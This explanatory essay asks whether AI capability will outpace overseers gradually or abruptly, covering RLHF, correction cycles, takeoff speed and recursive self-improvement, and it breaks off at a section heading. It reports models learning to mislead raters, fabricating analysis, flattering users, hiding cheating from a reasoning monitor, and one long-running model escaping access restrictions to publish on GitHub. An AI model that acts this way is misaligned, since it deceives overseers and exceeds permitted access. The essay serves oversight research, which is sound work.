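# Will AI systems outgrow their overseers gradually or abruptly?

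## What the overseer gap is, and what gradual and abrupt mean

People and companies that build AI systems judge them by rating answers, running tests, and reading logs, and they change a system when something is wrong. The overseer of an AI system is whoever or whatever does this judging and correcting: people, their tools, the AI models they trust, and the institution around them. The overseer gap is how far a system's ability on a task exceeds its overseer's ability to judge that task. When the gap is wide, the overseer mistakes bad work for good and doesn't correct the system that produced it.

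AI systems are getting better at more and more tasks, and researchers disagree about whether the gap between these systems and their overseers will open gradually or abruptly. A gradual gap would open in steps small enough for people to notice a failure and repair it before the next step. An abrupt gap would open faster than anyone can make repairs.

### How training depends on the judge

A language model begins as a knowledgeable but erratic predictor of text. Developers use judgements of its output to turn it into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) explains that RLHF is used because people can often recognise a good answer, even though nobody can easily write down a formula for one. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the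 better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose. They then repeatedly adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

In a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI model does some or all of the rating, following a written set of principles called a "constitution". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the model being trained the generator and the model that rates it the evaluator. Developers still use human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which covers the model's safety and capabilities, describes post-training towards the values in Anthropic's constitution and also mentions crowd workers who choose between outputs.

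*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures of a model's work. R* is the work's actual quality, which typically takes experts without a time limit to establish and is too expensive to measure at scale. R-human is the verdict of an individual judge with a few minutes to spare. R-train is a cheap automatic score that stands in for such judges, and training directly optimizes this score rather than R*. A correct answer should raise all three. An answer that merely looks correct to a hurried reader raises only R-human and R-train, but training rewards both equally.

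Feedback training is therefore roughly as good as its evaluator, who may not know whether an output is good. *Superalignment*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a hypothetical system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater could not tell whether the code contains a security backdoor, and so would have no basis for rewarding or penalising it.

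A biased evaluator is arguably worse, since the model can learn the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts earlier work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user already believes, which found that raters in existing human preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from this, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence as mostly observational. Developers also seldom report how reliable their raters are. In one review, most of the major RLHF papers gave no figures for how often raters agreed with each other. If an AI evaluator replaces the raters, training still depends on the evaluator's judgment, but that judgment is now the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that replacing the raters further weakens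 human feedback as a means of correction.

### Judging and doing

The gap compares two different abilities, so it helps to measure both by task difficulty. Let a(x) be the difficulty of the hardest version of task x that the system does reliably, and let j(x) be the difficulty of the hardest version on which the overseer reliably tells good work from bad. The gap on that task is a(x) − j(x), and it is open when this difference is positive.

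The overseer gap has to be a separate number for each task, because abilities are uneven. A system can be superb at programming and poor at planning, and an average would not describe its ability at either. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also defines levels of AI by comparing AI and human work task by task. With A for an AI, H for a human and U for the true quality of a piece of work, a narrow AI satisfies U(A(x)) ≥ U(H(x)) on only one task. A general AI satisfies it on every task, and a superintelligence is far ahead of the human on every task.

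Those inequalities compare how well people and AI systems do a task, but a system that does a task better than people has not necessarily outgrown them as overseers, because judging work is often easier than doing it. Aschenbrenner needs months or years to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good, though perhaps longer to catch fraud. A reviewer can therefore oversee a system that writes better papers than the reviewer could. This advantage eventually runs out. Situational Awareness points out that GPT-2, or even GPT-3, could not reliably have detected bad intent in the output of the much stronger GPT-4.

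The size of the advantage depends on the task. If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, a small computer program can check it line by line, however hard it was to find and whoever or whatever found it. A system's ability to find such proofs could therefore rise enormously while the gap stayed near zero, though somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. Much of this assurance is lost when the proof is in ordinary prose. Kim and colleagues imagine a mediocre mathematician overseeing an AI that claims to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, in a novel way. The mathematician has no correct proof to compare it with and may not be able to follow the argument.

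A thirty-year plan for a country's pension system is harder still to judge. An overseer can check the arithmetic and the citations, but whether the plan is good depends on births, wages and elections decades away. The first real evidence arrives long after the government has had to decide, and even then nobody can see how the rejected plan would have done. Until then, it is difficult to tell a reviewer with good judgement from one with strong opinions. Judging such a plan may be about as hard as making one, and an AI system would need only a modest lead in planning to open a gap.

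### Three levels of overseer

The number j(x) depends on who is judging and with what. The first level is a person without AI help. Wen and colleagues gave ten students with Python experience ten minutes per program to decide whether AI-written solutions to programming problems were correct. The students could write and run their own test cases, and the researchers checked their verdicts against a much fuller set of about 34 tests per problem. The students misjudged 31.3% of the programs the model wrote before feedback training and 45.7% of those it wrote afterwards. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, and clearly not superhuman. Even so, a judge with ten minutes and a few simple tests often couldn't tell whether its programs were correct. A judge with the full set of tests would have made none of those errors, because those tests defined a correct program.

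The rise from 31.3% to 45.7% is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the study's other half, where a model answered questions about long stories, the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. The reward model was not given the story at all. They fixed these faults and re-ran one setting with a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign of trouble, a rising score with falling accuracy, went away. They did not repeat the human study or re-run the programming half, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts lost text too. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The increase is therefore weak evidence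 about ordinary training. The 31.3% comes from before the disputed stage, and it is enough to show how much a judge's time and tools matter.

At the second level, a person works with AI tools. In the million-line example, confirming a bug after an assistant flags line 394,894 as suspicious is much easier than finding it from scratch. Such help can raise j(x) a good deal. But the person now looks where the assistant directs them, so their judgment depends partly on the assistant being competent and honest.

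The third level is an institution with tests, monitors and records. Anthropic used summarising tools running on an earlier model, Opus 4.8, to review roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Claude Opus 5's training. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a human examined the noteworthy claims. The clearest worrying pattern was confident answers that the model's own thinking text could not support. In one episode, a visual puzzle about a folded cube, the model settled on B in its thinking text as the usual answer to such puzzles, then replied with an analysis of the diagonals that it had never done. Someone who read only the reply would have had little chance of noticing. Anthropic could also read the thinking text and compare the episode with the others, so its gap on this task was smaller than the user's.

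Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a sibling model, Claude Sonnet 5, reports that during training the model fabricated information more often, especially when a task did not supply enough information to solve it. This is close to what Chandna and colleagues suspected in the academic code, so giving a model too little context may not be a mistake limited to one experiment.

An institution does not necessarily have the smallest gap. Quite possibly no person reads what Opus 4.8 leaves out of its summaries, and the one employee who would have recognised a flaw may never see the transcript.

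### Superalignment and takeoff

Superalignment is the problem of making systems more capable than their overseers do what people intended. The word spread after OpenAI set up a team under that name in 2023. Kim and colleagues formally define ordinary alignment as bringing an AI's performance close to a human's, so that |U(A) − U(H)| < ε. This stops making sense once the AI is far better than any human, because human performance is then only a minimum. They therefore distinguish a model's capacity, the knowledge and skills inside it, from its capability, how well it actually behaves. Superalignment then means raising capability to match a superhuman capacity without changing that capacity. For example, a model that understands what honesty requires should also behave honestly.

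No human can supply U, the true measure of quality, for superhuman tasks, so developers have to approximate it, which brings back the problem of the judge. Their definition also concerns a system that surpasses all humans in general, but the problem begins earlier, with the first task on which a(x) exceeds j(x).

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Most writing about pace, including Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on the subject, is about takeoff. It is a separate matter from the date at which such AI arrives, and from the overseer gap too, which can open on particular tasks well before any takeoff. Discussions of takeoff tend to run together four properties:

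- speed, or how much changes per month or year of calendar time;
- continuity, or whether progress comes without jumps;
- predictability, or whether anyone could have forecast it;
- visibility, or whether the overseer can see how capable the system is now.

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes fast growth from a sudden jump. Its example of very fast growth without a jump is an ability that doubles every month, then every week, then every day.

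The chapter is less strict about the third property, since it also treats continuity as a measure of surprise. But a continuous change can be hard to predict, as with outdoor temperature, which moves continuously even though nobody can say what it will be at noon six weeks from now. A jump can also be predictable. If a company announces a release date and publishes test results in advance, its customers know which day the jump will come.

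Visibility is a separate matter, because it concerns whether the overseer can see a change as it happens. Suppose a model gets slightly better every week at guessing what its grader will reward, and the overseer records only the grades. The skill grows smoothly, but on the overseer's chart the model appears to be getting steadily better at its job.

### Gradual and abrupt

Whether the gap opens gradually or abruptly depends on the correction cycle, the time needed to detect a failure, find its cause, fix it and check the fix. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety rules, are a familiar example. Someone discovers one, and the developers work out why it succeeds, patch the next version and test again. CeSIA uses this example to explain why speed matters for safety, since this process works only while there is time for another round.

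The gap opens gradually when it grows by amounts small enough for the overseer to notice and correct before the next increase. It opens abruptly when it grows by more than the overseer can correct in one cycle. Either a jump or fast, smooth growth can cause this, but a jump small enough for the overseer to correct within a cycle does not count as abrupt.

The same growth can be abrupt for one overseer and gradual for another, depending on the length of the correction cycle. Suppose the cycle takes six months and the overseer's ability to judge stays the same. A system whose ability doubles every two years gains about 19% in one cycle, while a system whose ability doubles every month becomes 64 times as capable. Both grow smoothly and exponentially. If the cycle takes a week instead, the second system gains only about 17% before the overseer finishes a round of repairs. That growth is gradual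 only if the overseer can correct a gain of that size, which depends on the task.

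## How small steps let overseers correct mistakes

If AI systems outgrow their overseers gradually, overseers can use each system to prepare for the next. They can find and fix flaws in the current one, then apply what they learned to a successor that is only slightly more capable.

### The correction cycle, stage by stage

The cycle of detecting, diagnosing and fixing mistakes, then verifying the fixes, starts with a test or a release and leads into building the next system. OpenAI went through most of these stages in public in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates and the reasoning.

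A test can catch a fault only if it creates conditions in which the fault can appear and records something that would reveal it. OpenAI checked the update with prepared question sets, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial with a small number of users. The results generally looked good, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The trial recorded signals such as thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred, and flattery may well improve both.

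To detect a mistake, overseers need someone who can tell that the output is bad and a way for that judgement to reach whoever decides. Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT‑4o, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against good test results and launched anyway, which it now calls the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so many people were in a position to notice the fault, and most people can recognise gushing praise.

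To diagnose a fault, developers need a record of what they changed. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone did harm in combination. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A fix has to remove the fault without adding another. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could do this before fully understanding the cause because it still had an older version that behaved acceptably. A developer can't do this if all its older versions share the fault.

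Verifying a fix requires a test that the developers did not tune the fix to pass. OpenAI had little to verify because it went back to a familiar model. If it had repaired the new model instead, it would have needed a test for sycophancy, which it was only then adding to its release process. Somebody also has to change how the next system is built and approved to apply what was learned. OpenAI promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good.

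OpenAI removed the sycophantic version about five days after the rollout began. The cycle worked, though in favourable circumstances. It took five days only to contain the failure, and on 2 May OpenAI was still working out exactly what had gone wrong.

### How much the gap grows in one cycle

AI systems keep improving while an overseer works through a cycle. Let g_s be the rate at which the system's ability grows, g_o the rate at which the overseer's ability to judge it grows, and T the length of the cycle. Then:

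gap added per cycle = (g_s − g_o) × T

If the rates change during the cycle, the same relation holds for their averages. An overseer can keep the addition small by improving faster, finishing sooner, or slowing the system down.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) came out. If a correction cycle takes six months and the overseer's abilities don't improve in that time, the gap between the overseer and the best model grows by about 7 points. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 7.4 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025. An overseer who began correcting a fault in GPT-5.2 Pro would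 be overseeing a model about as capable as Claude Fable 5 by the time they finished.

At double the pace, the gap grows by 14 points in the same six months. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) are also 14 points apart, but their releases were almost fifteen months apart.

| System's growth (points a year) | Overseer's growth (points a year) | Cycle | Gap added per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
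| 14 | 0 | 6 months | 7 |
| 28 | 0 | 6 months | 14 |
| 28 | 0 | 3 months | 7 |
| 14 | 10 | 6 months | 2 |
| 28 | 10 | 6 months | 9 |

The last two rows show an overseer who improves by an assumed 10 points a year and nearly keeps up at the present pace. Doubling the pace more than quadruples how much the gap grows each cycle. Halving the length of the cycle makes up for this only if the overseer's own growth also doubles, or was zero to begin with.

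Index points do not measure danger. The same seven-point gain could consist of better answers to exam questions or include a new ability to mislead a grader. The index also measures how well models do tasks, not how well anyone judges them, so expressing the overseer's growth rate in the same units is only a convenience. The scores are also inexact; Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The larger problem is that nobody knows how many points an overseer can correct in one cycle.

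### Reasons to expect small steps

The best-known case for gradual progress is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a companion test, in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with Christiano's starting point of roughly 3%, so even his slow takeoff would be an upheaval. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

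Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. He adds that it would change the world almost as much, so the world will already look very different when the powerful one arrives. The obvious counterexample is the human brain, which is not very different from a chimpanzee's but has had vastly more effect. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, and that people usually improve a technology smoothly when they are trying to. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

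In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an annotated reading of the essay followed by a conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that precursors will exist, but says that one with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. His example is the Wright brothers, who built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. He also expects regulation and slow institutions to keep world output close to its trend until very late. If that happens, the output test could fail even if AI abilities grew in small steps.

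The argument that small steps help overseers doesn't need Christiano's second step in exactly this form. A weaker system could help its overseers without affecting the economy, as long as it showed a weaker version of the fault they will have to deal with later.

Jan Kulveit argues in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) that continuous progress will produce intermediate systems, such as a model that has some tendency to deceive but is bad at it. Developers could test each model on a set of deception tasks, which he calls tripwires, and slow down or stop when scores start to rise. They would then have more than one attempt at alignment, and could perhaps use a system about as capable as themselves to help align its successor.

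Kulveit adds that continuous progress is not necessarily safe. A commenter on the post raised a hypothetical system that improves smoothly from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that a sensible developer would have oversight fast enough to halt the training run partway.

Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe relies on a related assumption, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call approximate continuity in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. If they are right, developers can build tests and safeguards in advance for the abilities they foresee, instead of preparing for arbitrarily powerful systems that could appear at any time.

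Shah and colleagues' first reason is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are trying to improve the same thing. The work divides into many smaller problems. If progress depends on solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems can substitute for one another, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, so it varies less. Shah and colleagues check this against a historical search by Katja Grace and others, which found several advances worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Because the search was so broad, Grace still concluded that the base rate was relatively low.

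The other reasons concern AI itself. On sufficiently broad benchmarks, ordinary scaling has tended not to produce sudden large gains. Surprises on narrow tasks are fairly rare, and performance almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling. Shah and colleagues are also unconvinced by the specific proposals for how a future jump might happen. Their plan can tolerate some surprises, as long as models don't go from incapable to reliable in one step, the surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each is confined to a narrow ability.

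This assumption is weaker than it first appears because it places no limit on progress per month. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, research effort may increase very quickly, and capabilities could rise extremely fast from month to month while staying exactly on trend with effort. An overseer's cycle takes calendar time, so DeepMind's evidence for smoothness does not show that the gap will open gradually. Shah and colleagues recognise the problem and propose having AI do much of the safety work as well, which raises g_o and shortens T in the formula.

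In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that if AGI is one point in a series of systems, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore favors iterative deployment, which means releasing each system, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next. If AGI will instead arrive in one leap, developers can only rehearse for that moment, and should treat present systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2.

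*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders' reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning, suggests that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems during takeoff. Starting takeoff sooner could therefore make sense if it made takeoff slower. One reader objected that a company cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

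Iterative deployment can also create pressure to release models. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the company's post tilts it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI had itself listed accelerating an unsafe race as a possible downside of deployment, and said it would change its plans significantly if the downsides outweighed the benefits. Release can shorten the cycle by exposing faults sooner, but if it also leads competitors to speed up, g_s rises and some of the gain is lost.

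### What correction needs besides small steps

Small steps in AI progress help overseers correct mistakes only if failures appear early, resemble later failures, and have fixes that also work on the next system. Developers also have to act on what they find.

The evidence that failures show early is mixed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave already had a section against sycophancy. The company still missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update before releasing it. A failure that nobody has thought of is presumably harder to test for.

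OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case. The company gave a limited number of staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. On one benchmark, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company used. It got round the restrictions on outside access and published them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour, and earlier models that met such restrictions had stopped and reported back.

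Anyone who had watched only the earlier models would have been falsely reassured. It is unclear whether those models lacked the inclination to get round a restriction or only the persistence and skill. If they had tried and failed, their attempts could have served as a warning. Iterative deployment did help, because the failure appeared before wider release, while staff were monitoring the model. But although OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The method was only a faster way to train a small language model, so nobody was hurt, but a different leak might have done damage that no rollback could repair.

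Early failures may also be poor guides to later ones. In a statement of its approach, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Ordinary users could see GPT-4o's flattery for themselves. A more capable model might flatter a chemist by agreeing with a mistaken hypothesis and supplying technical reasons that few people could check. Some critics also argue that the last step differs in kind from the earlier ones, so practice on weaker systems cannot prepare overseers for it.

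Whether a fix carries over depends partly on what developers reward. A reasoning model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is about to cheat, and an obvious remedy is to penalise the model during training whenever a monitor finds such a passage. Researchers have found that this can teach a model to cheat without writing down its plan, since that also avoids the penalty. Shah and colleagues warn against training on a monitor's verdicts for this reason. Such a fix leaves overseers worse off than before, because they detect fewer failures, which looks like success, and begin the next cycle with a less informative monitor.

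OpenAI reports a better result with its long-running model. After pausing access, it turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can halt it. Better results on the new tests correlated with safer behaviour in use. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and by July 2026 had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own assessment of a few weeks' use, and the model may not have attempted the same misconduct in the replays. The result also covers only one model, and doesn't show whether the repair will work on a more capable successor.

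Developers do sometimes act on what they find, as OpenAI did in both cases. But acting was relatively easy, because the company could return to an older GPT-4o and the long-running model was still in limited internal use. OpenAI had gone ahead with the GPT-4o launch when the numbers were good and the evidence of a problem was a few testers' unease. Yudkowsky doubts that clearer warnings would be enough. He points to the COVID-19 pandemic, which developed fairly smoothly and in full view while regulators kept to their usual pace. He also expects that if one developer stopped, another would carry on.

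The same disagreement appears in the comments on Kulveit's post. The commenter who gave the 24-hour example actually expects progress to superintelligence to take a year or two, but thinks the extra time would make little difference because the safety problems would be hard to solve and competition would rule out a pause. Kulveit thinks developers have a decent chance of stopping at or before roughly human level. He suggests that by then people may be alarmed by a smaller AI disaster or by how good AI has become at manipulating them.

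## How AI research done by AI could speed up the opening

An overseer who plans around a six-month correction cycle assumes that AI will improve about as fast in the next six months as it did in the last six. That assumption fails if AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, because each improved system then helps build the next. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could abruptly open the gap between AI systems and their overseers, even without any single jump in ability.

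### From Good's argument to a growth model

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument establishes that there is a feedback loop, but not how much each machine would improve on the last. A machine might design a successor 10% better than itself, that successor might design one only 1% better, and the next improvement might be 0.1%. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, they would level off about 11% above the first machine.

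In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to build better minds, which can then do the same. Much of his evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are only a modest step up from chimpanzee brains, but that step had a huge effect. He took this as a sign that the returns to better thinking don't fall steeply.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy modelled AI gradually automating the work of improving both chips and software. He and colleagues at the research group Forethought later narrowed the problem to software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much ability a developer gets from a given stock of chips. If the number of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on a single number, r, which is how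 many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

### A worked version of the loop

Let R be cumulative research input. The software level grows as R^r. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, so new research arrives at a rate proportional to the software level:

dR/dt = c × R^r

Solving this for the time R takes to double shows that each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few go like this:

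| Doubling of R | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 27.6 |

All three curves are smooth, but with r = 1.5, the fourth doubling and every later one takes less time than an overseer's six-month correction cycle. The software level rises by a factor of 1.6 in the first six months, 5 in the six months that begin with the fourth doubling, and 14 in the six months that begin with the fifth. An overseer who had coped comfortably in the first year would have little reason to expect this from the curve so far. With r = 0.7, the gain per cycle shrinks from 29% in the first six months to 15% in the six months that begin with the fourth doubling.

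Small differences in r matter a great deal. At r = 1.2, the doubling time doesn't fall below six months until the seventh doubling, more than four years in. At r = 1.5, this takes a little over two years. But at r = 1.5, R also becomes infinite in month 41 of the equation, which is physically impossible. Something has to slow the loop before then, and the dispute is mostly about what will slow it and how soon.

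### What slows the loop

AI researchers in this model only have to think. Real researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple rule from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. Research output is then the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If the stock of chips is fixed, the loop weakens to

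dR/dt = c × R^(r/2)

and speeds up only if r is above 2. The case that exploded before, r = 1.5, now slows down, with doublings of 12, 14.3 and 17 months.

This may be too pessimistic about the loop. Better software also makes experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. If it helped experiments as much as it helps thinking, the original equation would hold again. Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a very large model, because if they can't, researchers have to run large ones. Companies also keep buying chips, which lets them run more experiments.

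Training also takes time, so a better algorithm can't speed up the next round of research until someone trains a model with it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to leave this delay out of its model of AI progress. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model's chance of a very fast takeoff fell. The delay may still not slow the loop enough for an overseer to keep up, since two three-month training runs fit inside a six-month correction cycle.

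New ideas also get harder to find over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring. In the AI loop, the extra research comes from better software instead of hiring, and r measures whether it grows faster than ideas get harder to find. An explosion is therefore possible even as ideas get harder to find, as long as r stays high enough.

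### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate the strength of the loop from public benchmarks and companies' own statements. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the existing evidence was not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that nearly all of it came from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

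From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, carried out an assessment at Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's staff benchmark scores for internal models, data on training compute and headcount, records of how much code people wrote, and figures for spending on AI agents. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

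The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's best estimate is that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From everything its staff saw, METR judges that overall, Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

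Unless overseers also improve faster, a doubled pace at least doubles how much the gap grows in each correction cycle.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, for example from a surge in chip purchases, did not cause the present acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but says this is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant. Models rarely make research contributions entirely on their own, although METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

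METR also looked for obstacles in algorithms, data, or the compute for training and experiments that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones. It has little confidence in this finding because its picture of the obstacles changed several times as more detailed information came in. The finding is the most important one in the report for the worked model, because a fixed supply of experiment compute was enough to turn r = 1.5 from an explosion into a slowdown there.

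Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

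The number also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments and includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, thinks it already has. The index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so the index alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

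A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assesses the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling a company's overall pace takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers, as Cotra shows in three steps.

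AI capability depends on software and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all of the acceleration, so it must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3 times, which follows if software previously provided between half and two-thirds of progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

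Research requires experiments as well as labour. Under the square-root rule, research output grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so producing 2 to 3 times the output takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips roughly made up for this. To sustain a faster pace, research labour has to grow faster, and since human hiring has not sped up, AI has to provide the extra labour. Cotra thinks that after several months at the new pace, the necessary speed-up may be around 10 times. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else, which would help far more than having ten times the staff, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

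The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds these results surprisingly close to her own figure.

This is thin support. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company equally faster. Cotra's figure is also very sensitive to its inputs. With METR's low figure of 1.3 in her first two steps, researchers need to be only 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast, but with its high figure of 3 they need to be 16 to 25 times as fast. Since her estimate could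 have come out almost anywhere between 2 and 25, its agreement with the other estimate of about 10 is less impressive.

Earlier claims of this kind met with much doubt. When Anthropic reported that one of its models made staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this meant the company would be indifferent between having the model and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without any AI, which the post called very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to the same figure and concluded that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's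 output at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree. An earlier METR experiment found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

### How AI Futures revised its forecasts

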